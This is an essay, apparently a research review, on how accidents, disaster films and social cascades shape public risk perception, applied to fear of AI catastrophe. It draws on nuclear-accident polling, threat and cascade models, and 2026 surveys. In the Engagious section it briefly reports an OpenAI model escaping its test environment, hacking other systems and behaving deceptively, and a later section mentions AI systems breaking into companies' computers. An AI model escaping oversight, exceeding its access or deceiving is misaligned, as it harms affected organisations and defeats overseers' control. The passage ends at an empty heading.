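Events that do little harm can change people's judgement of a risk more than highly destructive ones do. Floods and hurricanes hardly changed American opinion about climate change. But Americans turned sharply against nuclear power, at least for a while, after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. The accident did no apparent damage to anyone's health. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, supporters of new nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it.

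Researchers have attributed such reactions to how memory works, what people infer about a technology from an accident, and how news of the accident spreads. People may also simply be learning from evidence, as they should.

### Availability

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that this is usually a sensible shortcut, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when examples come to mind easily for some other reason.

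In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, such as K, appears more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. All five are more common as the third letter. But it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people judged the first position to be more common for most of the consonants.

People don't need to recall the examples for this to happen. In another experiment, participants had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess had a correlation of 0.93 with the average number people listed. Someone answering a poll question about AI could therefore feel that there are many examples of dangerous AI without thinking of any particular one.

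People have no examples to recall of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to imagine a story that leads from the present to the event, and judge how likely the event is by how plausible the story seems. If they can't think of a reasonable story, they consider the event very unlikely or impossible. A real incident in which an AI system escaped from a test could make human extinction seem more likely by giving people the beginning of a story they previously could not imagine.

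One event could also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cited a 1962 study of flood plains by Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper bound on the losses managers thought they should worry about. By analogy, people who hear about an AI system breaking into a company's computers may come to expect more break-ins, but nothing worse.

Tversky and Kahneman ran ten experiments on tasks such as counting words and estimating combinations. They also suggested, but did not test, that a driver who passes an overturned car temporarily thinks an accident more likely, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. Because they described the driver's reaction as temporary, availability by itself gives little reason to expect a lasting change.

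### What people infer from an accident

Availability also doesn't explain why a harmless reactor accident can matter more to people than a train crash that kills dozens. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) explained this by how people see different hazards. Some hazards inspire dread because they seem uncontrollable and could kill a great many people at once. Some seem unfamiliar because they are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. When a hazard has both qualities, people tend to treat even a small accident as a warning about the whole technology, which Slovic called the accident's signal value.

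*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) contrasts a train crash with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. People believe they understand trains, so they learn little from a crash, and few apart from the victims' families and friends change their behaviour. A small reactor or laboratory accident can suggest that the people in charge don't understand what they are doing, and that something worse will follow.

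An event can have signal value without doing any physical harm. Kasperson and colleagues suggested several examples, though they did not measure how people reacted to any of them. People may take a scientific dispute as a sign that the experts don't understand the hazard. When a regulator or company official resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are concealing the danger. Even a reassuring statement that a contaminant poses a very low risk compared with others can suggest that the authorities don't care who gets hurt.

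AI catastrophe has both of Slovic's qualities strongly. It could kill everyone, and even specialists disagree about how it might happen. Small AI incidents are therefore likely to cause more alarm than their damage would justify. Storms and floods are more like the train crash because they are familiar. This may be one reason extreme weather changes so few minds about climate change.

### How reactions grow or fade as news spreads

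Most people learn about accidents from somebody else. Kasperson and colleagues compared the way this news spreads to the amplification of a radio signal. It passes through "stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version. The public's reaction can be much stronger or much weaker than experts' assessment of the danger would suggest.

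Kasperson and colleagues identified four features of information that can strengthen people's reactions: how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations it carries. A large volume of coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate, because it keeps attention on one danger and reminds people of earlier failures. One dramatic example was a report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Reassurance may not undo the effect of such reports. Kasperson and colleagues quoted the physicist Alvin Weinberg's observation that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

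The consequences can also spread to others who had no part in the event. Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese after finding bacterial contamination. French producers of the cheese expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. Similarly, an incident at one AI company could damage trust in all of them.

Reactions can also be too weak. Kasperson and colleagues gave as examples smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. All three are well-documented dangers that drew relatively little public interest.

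The social amplification framework fits almost any outcome, which is its weakness. It can explain a strong public reaction as amplification of the risk and a weak one as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet a theory, and left open whether it could be used to predict which events would cause alarm. It is more useful as a guide to what to look for after an AI incident, such as who reported it first, how long the coverage lasted and whether experts disagreed about its meaning.

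### What a rational person would conclude

A large reaction to one event can be reasonable. Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory, gives how much new evidence should change a person's belief in a claim. The change depends on how likely the person thought the claim was beforehand, and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that developers cannot reliably contain their AI systems. She then reads that a system has escaped from a test. She thinks the probability of such a report is 0.6 if developers can't contain their systems and 0.2 if they can. Her new estimate should be:

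(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

One report should therefore more than double her estimate. In odds, her original estimate was 1 to 4. The report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her new odds are 3 to 4.

The next day she sees the same story on television. Once an escape is in the news, television would cover it whether or not developers can generally contain their systems, so the broadcast is no evidence either way and her estimate should stay at 43%. Availability predicts that her estimate will rise again, because the repetition makes the escape easier to remember. If she mistakes the broadcast for news of a separate escape, her odds become 9 to 4, or about 69%. That figure would be justified if there had been a second escape, independent of the first. Some follow-up stories would justify a smaller rise, for example one in which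 an investigator confirms a report she had doubted.

Bayes' rule also implies that periods without incidents should reduce concern. If no escape had occurred, the woman's estimate should have fallen from 20% to about 11%, because an absence of escapes is twice as likely if developers can contain their systems as if they can't. But the absence of incidents could justify only a little of the fall in Americans' concern about extinction in 2023 and 2024, because experts had mostly warned about systems that did not yet exist.

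People can also rationally disagree about what an incident means. A man may believe that careful companies report as many escapes as careless ones because they test their systems more aggressively. If so, a report of an escape should not change his estimate at all. He and the woman disagree about how to interpret such reports, and more reports of the same kind won't settle the argument.

A person can lose confidence in containment without expecting a catastrophe. Suppose the woman thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if developers can't contain their systems and 1% if they can. The report raises her overall estimate from 2.8% to 4.9%. That is a large proportional increase, but she would probably still tell a pollster that a catastrophe was unlikely.

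People sometimes revise their beliefs in roughly this way. *How Do Risk Perceptions Respond to Information?* (Smith and Johnson, 1988) surveyed households in Maine that had received information about radon in their homes and water. A modified version of the Bayesian model described their changes of mind reasonably well, and those who had done something to reduce the radon reported a lower risk afterwards. News of an AI incident is much harder to interpret than information about one's own home, and few people can reduce the danger themselves.

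### Near misses

If an AI system escapes from a test and staff stop it before it does any damage, some people may conclude that the safeguards work, while others may conclude that only luck prevented something worse.

In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew of an earlier near miss, in which a danger had passed harmlessly by luck, made riskier decisions than people who had no such information. Those who knew of the near miss seemed to count it as a success. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but more when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened.

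How people should interpret a near miss depends on what prevented the disaster. If a safeguard worked as designed, that is some evidence that it will work again. But even a long run of harmless incidents is weak reassurance if the outcomes depended on chance. For example, if each incident has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a disaster, the probability that 20 in a row all end harmlessly is still about two in three.

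Americans drew opposing lessons from Three Mile Island. Resources reported that optimists noted that the emergency systems had worked and nobody had been hurt, while pessimists thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. In three early national polls, between 50% and 75% of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. Yet in the week after the accident, 67% considered nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, slightly more than the 64% who had thought so the previous October. Many people apparently decided that such accidents would happen again and that the plants could withstand them.

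### Opinion after nuclear accidents

Nuclear power offers the best record of how accidents affect opinion about a feared technology. Besides Three Mile Island, the best-known accidents are the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 and the failure of several reactors at Fukushima, Japan, after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. The polls in the table come from Resources, *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988), *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* (Koch, 2011), and PR News' *Following Japan's Crises, American Public Is Divided on Nuclear*.

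| Accident | Country and measure | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | United States, lead of supporters of new plants over opponents (Harris) | 26 points | 1 point | 19 points in August 1979, 12 in January 1980 |
| Chernobyl | Yugoslavia, opposed to nuclear power | 42% | 78% | 66% after a year |
| Chernobyl | United States, opposed to nuclear power | 43% | 49% | still above 43% after a year |
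| Fukushima | United States, in favour of more nuclear power (Pew) | 47% | 39% | |
| Fukushima | United States, lead of supporters of new plants over opponents (Harris) | 17 points, three years earlier | 2 points | |

The figures for Three Mile Island make the change in opinion look larger than it was, because each person who switches from support to opposition reduces supporters' lead over opponents by two. In January 1980, nine months after the accident, the lead was 14 points smaller than before it, which Resources converted to a net gain of 7 points for opponents. During the recovery, support fell again when a commission of inquiry published its report in late October 1979, and opponents briefly outnumbered supporters. This second fall fits the idea that later coverage can revive a reaction, although the report also contained new information.

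Comparing two polls taken years apart can make an accident seem more important than it was. Gallup found that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976, 60% in April 1979, just after Three Mile Island, and 73% in June 1986, just after Chernobyl. Most of the rise between the first two polls had probably happened before Three Mile Island. Harris found 56% opposed to a local plant in October 1978, five months before the accident, and a poll that repeated the question shortly after the accident found virtually no change. Likewise, most of any change between AI polls taken far apart could have happened before the event that seems to explain it.

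Chernobyl was a far worse accident, and it affected opinion in some countries much more than in others. In polls that Hohenemser and Renn collected from 11 countries, opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12 in France and by 6 in the United States. A year later, almost half of the overall increase remained, and opposition was still higher than before the accident in every country.

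The increase was larger in countries that had received more radiation, with a correlation of 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Hohenemser and Renn took this as a sign that the public's response was surprisingly rational. It was, in the sense that people exposed to more danger reacted more. But the polls asked about developing nuclear power in each respondent's own country, and the fallout in a place depended heavily on whether it had rained there, which is not evidence about the safety of reactors. People in the affected countries may have learned that a distant accident could reach them, or the restrictions on milk and vegetables may have made the danger easier to imagine. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is based on only 11 countries.

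Hohenemser and Renn also used research on Three Mile Island to explain why part of the increase lasts. People who were undecided before an accident turn against the technology and remain opposed, while many former supporters waver and then return to their old view if the accident doesn't affect them. Consistent with this, the initial increase was largest in countries where many people had no opinion beforehand, such as Greece and Yugoslavia. Many people have no settled opinion about AI catastrophe, so more of the effect of an AI disaster might last than the American figures for nuclear power suggest.

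Panel studies, which question the same people before and after an event, have found smaller effects than national polls, which usually interview different people each time. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* reports a survey of 69 people in southwestern Washington State, five months before the accident and one month after. Afterwards, they thought and talked more about the nuclear plant near them, but their ratings of how likely an accident was did not change significantly, and their expectations of cancer and genetic damage from an accident fell. A sample of 69 could easily miss a modest effect, and these people lived thousands of miles from Chernobyl. Still, the result suggests that an accident can make people think about a danger more without convincing them that it is greater. On 8 of the survey's 18 measures, people's earlier answers did not significantly predict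 their later ones, so some of the change in such surveys is probably noise.

Two Swiss panels surveyed people about nuclear power before and after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) surveyed 463 people in autumn 2010, immediately after the accident, and again in October 2011. Acceptance fell, but *Public preference of electricity options* (2014) describes the effect as only moderate. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed a separate panel of 561 people 15 months before the accident and 20 months after it. They found that those who stopped supporting nuclear power did so mainly because they now saw fewer benefits in it. That is surprising if accidents change opinion only by making a technology seem more dangerous. Perhaps the political debate afterwards persuaded people that the country could do without nuclear power.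 Something similar could happen with AI if an incident led people to question whether they needed more powerful systems.

In most countries, the effect of Fukushima on opinion was also partly temporary. Ipsos polled 24 countries in April 2011 and again later, and NS Energy reports that support for nuclear power rose between the two polls in 21 of them but fell further in Spain, Poland and Japan. Poortinga and colleagues compared national surveys from before and after the accident and found that attitudes in Britain stayed stable, while people in Japan lost confidence in nuclear safety and regulation. In Switzerland, according to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, coverage of nuclear power's drawbacks stayed high, but coverage of its benefits recovered to about its level before the accident.

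Slower changes can affect public opinion more than accidents do. American support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% some years later, and Gallup attributed this less to fear of accidents than to cheap oil and gas. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* examined opinion in more than 23 countries between 1996 and 2016. A model that treated changes in opinion as direct effects of the accident explained little, apart from a link between those changes and how much each country depended on nuclear energy.

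The same accident can coincide with opposite changes in opinion in different countries. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* found that after Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose substantially in Canada and Sweden, changed little in Japan and West Germany, and possibly fell in France. Although 76% of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic, opposition there had been falling since 1977, and the accident apparently did not stop the decline.

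### The Day After

A film about a disaster should be a good test of availability, because it gives people a vivid picture of the event but no evidence that it has become more likely. Under Bayes' rule, the film should not change their estimates unless it teaches them something they didn't know.

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war and its aftermath in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* credits the film with moving public opinion, but the evidence for that is weak.

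This is evidence against the idea that one good film could change how people see AI, but it isn't conclusive. By 1983 nearly everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, and the film appeared at a tense point in the Cold War, when nuclear war was already easy to imagine, so it had little to add. A film about an AI catastrophe could do more to change what people can imagine, though viewers could also dismiss it more easily as fantasy.

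### Two tests of opinion about AI

Message tests by Engagious, an American research firm, provide some evidence of how a real AI incident affects people. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. The script moved from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to emerging problems, and then to catastrophe and proposals for regulation.

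The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the July and August rounds, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, became public. According to Engagious' summary, an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The August script described this incident instead of the executives' warnings. Engagious reported that the new script was much more persuasive, and that participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

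All three psychological explanations fit this result. The incident gave people an example to remember, it suggested that a leading company couldn't control its systems, and they learned of it from a dramatic script written to persuade them. But the result also fits rational updating, since the incident was new information to most participants. The executives' warnings were weaker evidence for anyone who saw them as marketing and so expected to hear them whether or not the danger was real.

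The tests have serious limits. Engagious did not report its sample size, scores or sponsor, and it was looking for a convincing case for regulation. The script also changed in other ways. In August it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction or Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanizing. Nothing indicates that Engagious checked whether the effect lasted. In July, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the Hugging Face story may have affected policy views less than beliefs about the danger.

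*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's opinions before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on AI extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

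The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares recorded the median's move from the 40–60% range to the next one up as a rise of 20 points. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

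People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Bayes' rule would predict this if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. Repetition alone explains it less well, since people who had heard the arguments most often should then have changed their views at least as much as the rest. But newcomers may also have been more willing to give the answer the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous.

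The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and already put the chance at about 50% on average. In 2023, the median answer among AI researchers to a similar question was 5%, although the Harvard survey asked people to assume that nobody outside the companies would restrain AI development, which probably raised their answers. There was no comparison group or later survey, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. The event shows that arguments can change some people's minds, at least for an evening. Nobody has tested both an argument and an incident on similar people, so it isn't known which has more effect.

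Public debate can become more worried after an event without individuals changing their minds. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch in November 2022. The tone became more critical, mostly because sceptical people joined later, and the early enthusiasts mostly kept their opinions. Programmers and others in technical jobs tended to tweet early and favourably, and people who wrote for a living tended to arrive later and with more doubts.

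## Why many people change their minds at once

Many people can start saying or doing the same thing within days of each other even if their private views have barely changed. This happens when each person's willingness to act depends on how many others are already acting, so a change in a few people spreads to the rest. For the same reason, a worry that many people share can go unspoken for years.

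### Waiting for others to go first

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two options, such as whether to join a strike, whose costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before she does.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 joins once one person is rioting, then the person with a threshold of 2 joins those two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one broken window.

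These two crowds would look the same in a poll, since their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. Granovetter joked that newspapers would still report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker in the second.

Saying in public that AI might kill everyone could work similarly. The first person in an office to say it risks looking foolish, but that risk becomes very small once many colleagues have said it.

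The model also shows how gradual private change can produce a sudden public shift. Let *r* be the share of people who have acted so far, and F(*r*) the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. In the next round, the share who have acted is F(*r*), and the process stops when F(*r*) = *r*. Suppose that thresholds in a large population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, and that the average slowly falls as people become more worried:

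| Average threshold | Share of people who end up acting |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 28% | 1% |
| 26% | 3% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 24% | nearly 100% |

Lowering the average threshold from 30% to 25% adds only three percentage points to participation, but lowering it one more point, to 24%, brings in almost everyone. Even then, participation grows slowly at first. Although nobody's threshold changes between rounds, the share of people who have acted rises from 2% in the first round to 11% by the tenth, 19% by the twelfth and 82% by the fourteenth.

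Granovetter found a similar jump when he kept the average threshold at 25 and made the thresholds more varied. Once their standard deviation passed about 12.2, the final number of rioters in a crowd of 100 jumped from about 6 to nearly 100.

People also pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. Suppose a woman has a threshold of 50%, and 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot. She has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. If she counts each friend twice, she sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins. A researcher at an AI company might likewise speak out after a few colleagues do, even if the same number of strangers would have made no difference.

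One missing person probably matters less in a whole country than in Granovetter's square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated cascades, in which each person who acts makes it more likely that others will. In groups of 100, with thresholds near the point where Granovetter found the jump, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness, so that people sometimes joined before reaching their threshold or held back after passing it, the cascades went on to reach everyone. This happened faster in groups of 1,000, but groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

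Somebody who acts early for no particular reason can fill a gap that would otherwise stop a cascade, and large groups contain more such people. If real populations behave like the simulated ones, the public's general readiness to speak about AI matters more than whether any one person speaks first.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

People can respond to what others do or think only if they know about it, and others may hide it. In Granovetter's example, many women in a village might adopt family planning if enough others did, but those who already use it keep quiet, so the rest never learn that their thresholds have been passed. Social scientists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where many people share the same mistaken idea of what others think or do.

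The economist Timur Kuran studied a related behaviour, preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their views because of social pressure. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have used it to explain why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union were such a surprise. If opponents of a government praise it in public, each of them overestimates its support. Once a few protest openly, others learn that they are not alone, and the government can quickly lose its apparent support.

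Two large surveys have measured how far people misjudge public support for climate action. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of the country was worried about climate change or supported various policies, and compared their guesses with national polls. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and what share of their fellow citizens would. Our World in Data reports that people underestimated that share in every country.

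| Question | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change (United States) | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax (United States) | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land (United States) | 80% | 43% |
| Support 100% renewable electricity (United States) | 66% | 40% |
| Support the Green New Deal, a climate and jobs package (United States) | 66% | 38% |
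| Would give 1% of their income (125 countries) | 69% | 43% |

Between 79% and 88% of the Americans guessed too low, depending on the question. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but both groups' average guesses were below 50%.

These gaps may exaggerate how much support people are hiding. Some people who tell a survey they would give up 1% of their income probably wouldn't, so anyone who guesses that fewer would really pay may be partly right. Sparkman and colleagues also found that many answers clustered around 50% and 25%, which suggests that people were choosing convenient round numbers. Someone who has no idea and says "half" will underestimate support for any view that two-thirds of people hold. But this can't fully explain the gaps, because the average guesses were well below half.

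The same habit would make people overestimate how common a rare view is, which seems to have happened with AI. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the average guess at the share of Americans who thought extinction from AI was likely within ten years was double the actual share. So the only direct measurement for AI extinction gives no sign that many people were worried but each thought they were alone.

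That may have changed by 2026. Sparkman and colleagues cite research showing that people's perceptions of public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, particularly when opinion has changed recently and policy has not. Belief in the danger could have grown faster than people noticed, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 question. People can also misjudge favourable views of AI. In a survey and three laboratory experiments with about 1,070 people in total, participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it.

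There is better evidence of hidden opinion among the people who build AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that senior people softened their language for the press but told him privately that they were afraid. Two of his colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

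This looks like people with low thresholds joining in after the first one acts. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter that July asking the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. Much of the concern was therefore already public, even if few employees had stated it so bluntly.

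### Copying others for good reasons

People may also follow others because they think the others know something they don't. In 1992 the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that this can lead a whole crowd to the wrong conclusion even when everyone in it reasons well. They called the process an informational cascade.

Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning about AI is justified. Each person has a private hint, such as something they have read, that is right 60% of the time. They can see earlier people's decisions but not their hints.

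1. The first person follows her own hint.
2. The second follows hers if it agrees with the first person's decision. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and she tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both decided that the warning was justified, the third should agree even if her own hint points the other way. The first person's decision cancels out her hint, and the second person's tips the balance.
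4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have agreed whatever her hint was. She is therefore in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after her.

The first two people have a 48% chance of agreeing on the right answer and a 28% chance of agreeing on the wrong one. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, and the process in effect starts again with the next two. The crowd therefore ends up wrong 28 times out of 76, or 37% of the time. A thousand people do barely better than one person alone, who is wrong 40% of the time. If they had pooled their hints, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

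An information cascade rests on so little evidence that one good piece of public evidence can overturn it. People can copy calm as well as alarm. If they conclude that AI must be safe because nobody around them seems worried, one clear incident or credible witness could change many of their minds at once.

### When repetition makes a claim plausible

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a different process, the availability cascade, in which somebody expresses a view, others repeat it, and it seems more plausible the more often people come across it. Kuran and Sunstein thought this happens because people learn from what others appear to believe and adjust what they say in public to stay socially acceptable. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein called availability entrepreneurs, try to start cascades to advance their causes.

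Lichtenberg treats the information cascade as a formal version of the same idea, but the two differ in some cases. Somebody who copies others because their decisions are evidence should stop counting those decisions once she learns that they were copies too. Repetition can still affect her because it makes the claim easier to recall. She may also keep repeating a claim she privately doubts if she would lose friends by disagreeing, a motive that the 1992 model doesn't include.

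Either kind of cascade can spread a true claim or a false one. As Lichtenberg says, the huge reach of Coxon's post does not make his warning more credible than earlier ones that fewer people read. Calling the alarm a cascade does not refute the warning either. The number of people who reached the same conclusion independently should count instead. Three researchers who saw the same test results at the same company provide less evidence than three who worked separately, but more evidence than a single researcher whom thousands of people quote.

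Kuran and Sunstein thought that campaigns to start cascades could do good or harm. As safeguards, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from sudden mass demands for regulation, and building a scientific database that the public could easily use.

### How much depends on chance

If early choices matter so much, luck should help decide which warning spreads. We see only one outcome for each real warning, but an experiment can run the same contest several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in 2006 with an online music market, where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

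Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads gave a rough measure of each song's appeal. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

When listeners could see other people's choices, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different groups of listeners ended up with different winners. A song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Macy and Evtushenko cite the experiment as evidence that collective outcomes can depend heavily on the idiosyncratic choices of the first people to act.

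Chance probably plays a smaller part in what people believe about AI than in which songs they download. Downloading a free song commits nobody to anything, and people have more reason to think for themselves about a claim that they may die. Sharing a post is much more like downloading a song, so luck may have a great deal to do with which of several similar warnings goes viral.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, thinks the post spread because people had become readier to listen. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and argues that incidents and breakthroughs during 2026 had dried it out. This is plausible, and in Granovetter's terms it means that thresholds had fallen. But Lambert wrote after the post had spread. If it hadn't, someone could just as easily have said that people weren't ready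 to listen yet.

### Can anyone see a cascade coming?

That problem affects threshold models in general. Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and researchers who infer them from the order in which people joined can explain almost any outcome. Granovetter described David Dozier's attempt to do better, which relied on records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated from 18 of the villages how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted what had happened in the other five.

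When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted worse than standard methods did. When they explained more than half, it predicted much better, and many of its predictions were close to perfect. But Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. No comparable data exist for speaking out about AI, so nobody could have used the model to forecast the month in which concern would jump.

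People can also change at the same time without influencing each other. Granovetter borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which everyone in the street puts up an umbrella when a shower starts because of the rain. News that an AI system had escaped from a test could similarly alarm many readers separately. A cascade should speed up as more people join, while a reaction to shared news should be strongest at the start. The two overlap in practice because news also spreads from person to person.

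### Revealing opinion, changing it or drawing attention to it

People's attention, public statements and private beliefs can change separately. A viral post might reveal worries that people already had, persuade them of something new, or only get them talking about the subject for a week. It can also affect people differently. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, rejects Coxon's prediction, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he welcomed the post for showing how staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think. The post could have revealed what those staff already believed and also changed public opinion.

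About three months before the post, more than a quarter of voters had already said in the poll Jain reported that extinction from AI was likely. A similar figure after the post would not show that more people had come to believe this, even if people were talking about it much more.

The three possibilities should leave different traces:

| Measure | The post revealed hidden worry | The post changed minds | The post only drew attention |
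|---|---|---|---|
| How likely people think extinction is, in a disguised question | Steady | Rises | Steady |
| How likely they say it is, when asked directly | Rises towards the disguised figure | Rises | Steady |
| Willingness to raise the danger with friends or colleagues | Rises | Rises among those who changed their minds | Steady |
| Naming AI unprompted as a cause of extinction | Rises | Rises | Rises, then falls back |

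A list experiment is one way to disguise the question. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a fourth, that AI is likely to cause human extinction. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 1.8, about 30% of people agree with the fourth. If only 20% say so when asked directly, a third of those who believe it are hiding it. The method could measure hidden opinion about AI, which ordinary polls can't, but it is imprecise and needs thousands of respondents.

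The best evidence would come from a panel that interviews the same people before and after an event. Suppose the share who are concerned rises from 45% to 55%. This could mean that 10% of people became concerned and nobody stopped being concerned, or that 30% became concerned and 20% stopped. The second case would suggest that opinions are unsettled and could easily swing back, but two separate polls would show the same totals in both cases. The open-ended surveys that Otto describes have the same limitation, because they give only a total for each wave.

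A panel also has to be running before anyone knows an event is coming. Another problem is that asking people about extinction may make them think about it more. Researchers can reduce this second problem by waiting until after the event to survey some members of the panel, then comparing their answers with everyone else's. If a survey happens to be under way when the news breaks, they can also compare people interviewed the day before with those interviewed the day after, provided the two groups are otherwise alike.

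## The summer and autumn of 2026: incidents, a resignation and the polls

Americans' concern about AI ending humanity seems to have risen during the summer of 2026, while their expectations of how AI would affect everyday life hardly changed. The rise followed several incidents in which AI systems broke into real companies' computers, and a resignation post that drew more than 100 million views. Pollsters quickly measured the reaction, but many asked questions they had not asked before, so much of their data from that autumn cannot show how much opinion had changed.

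### The incidents and the resignation

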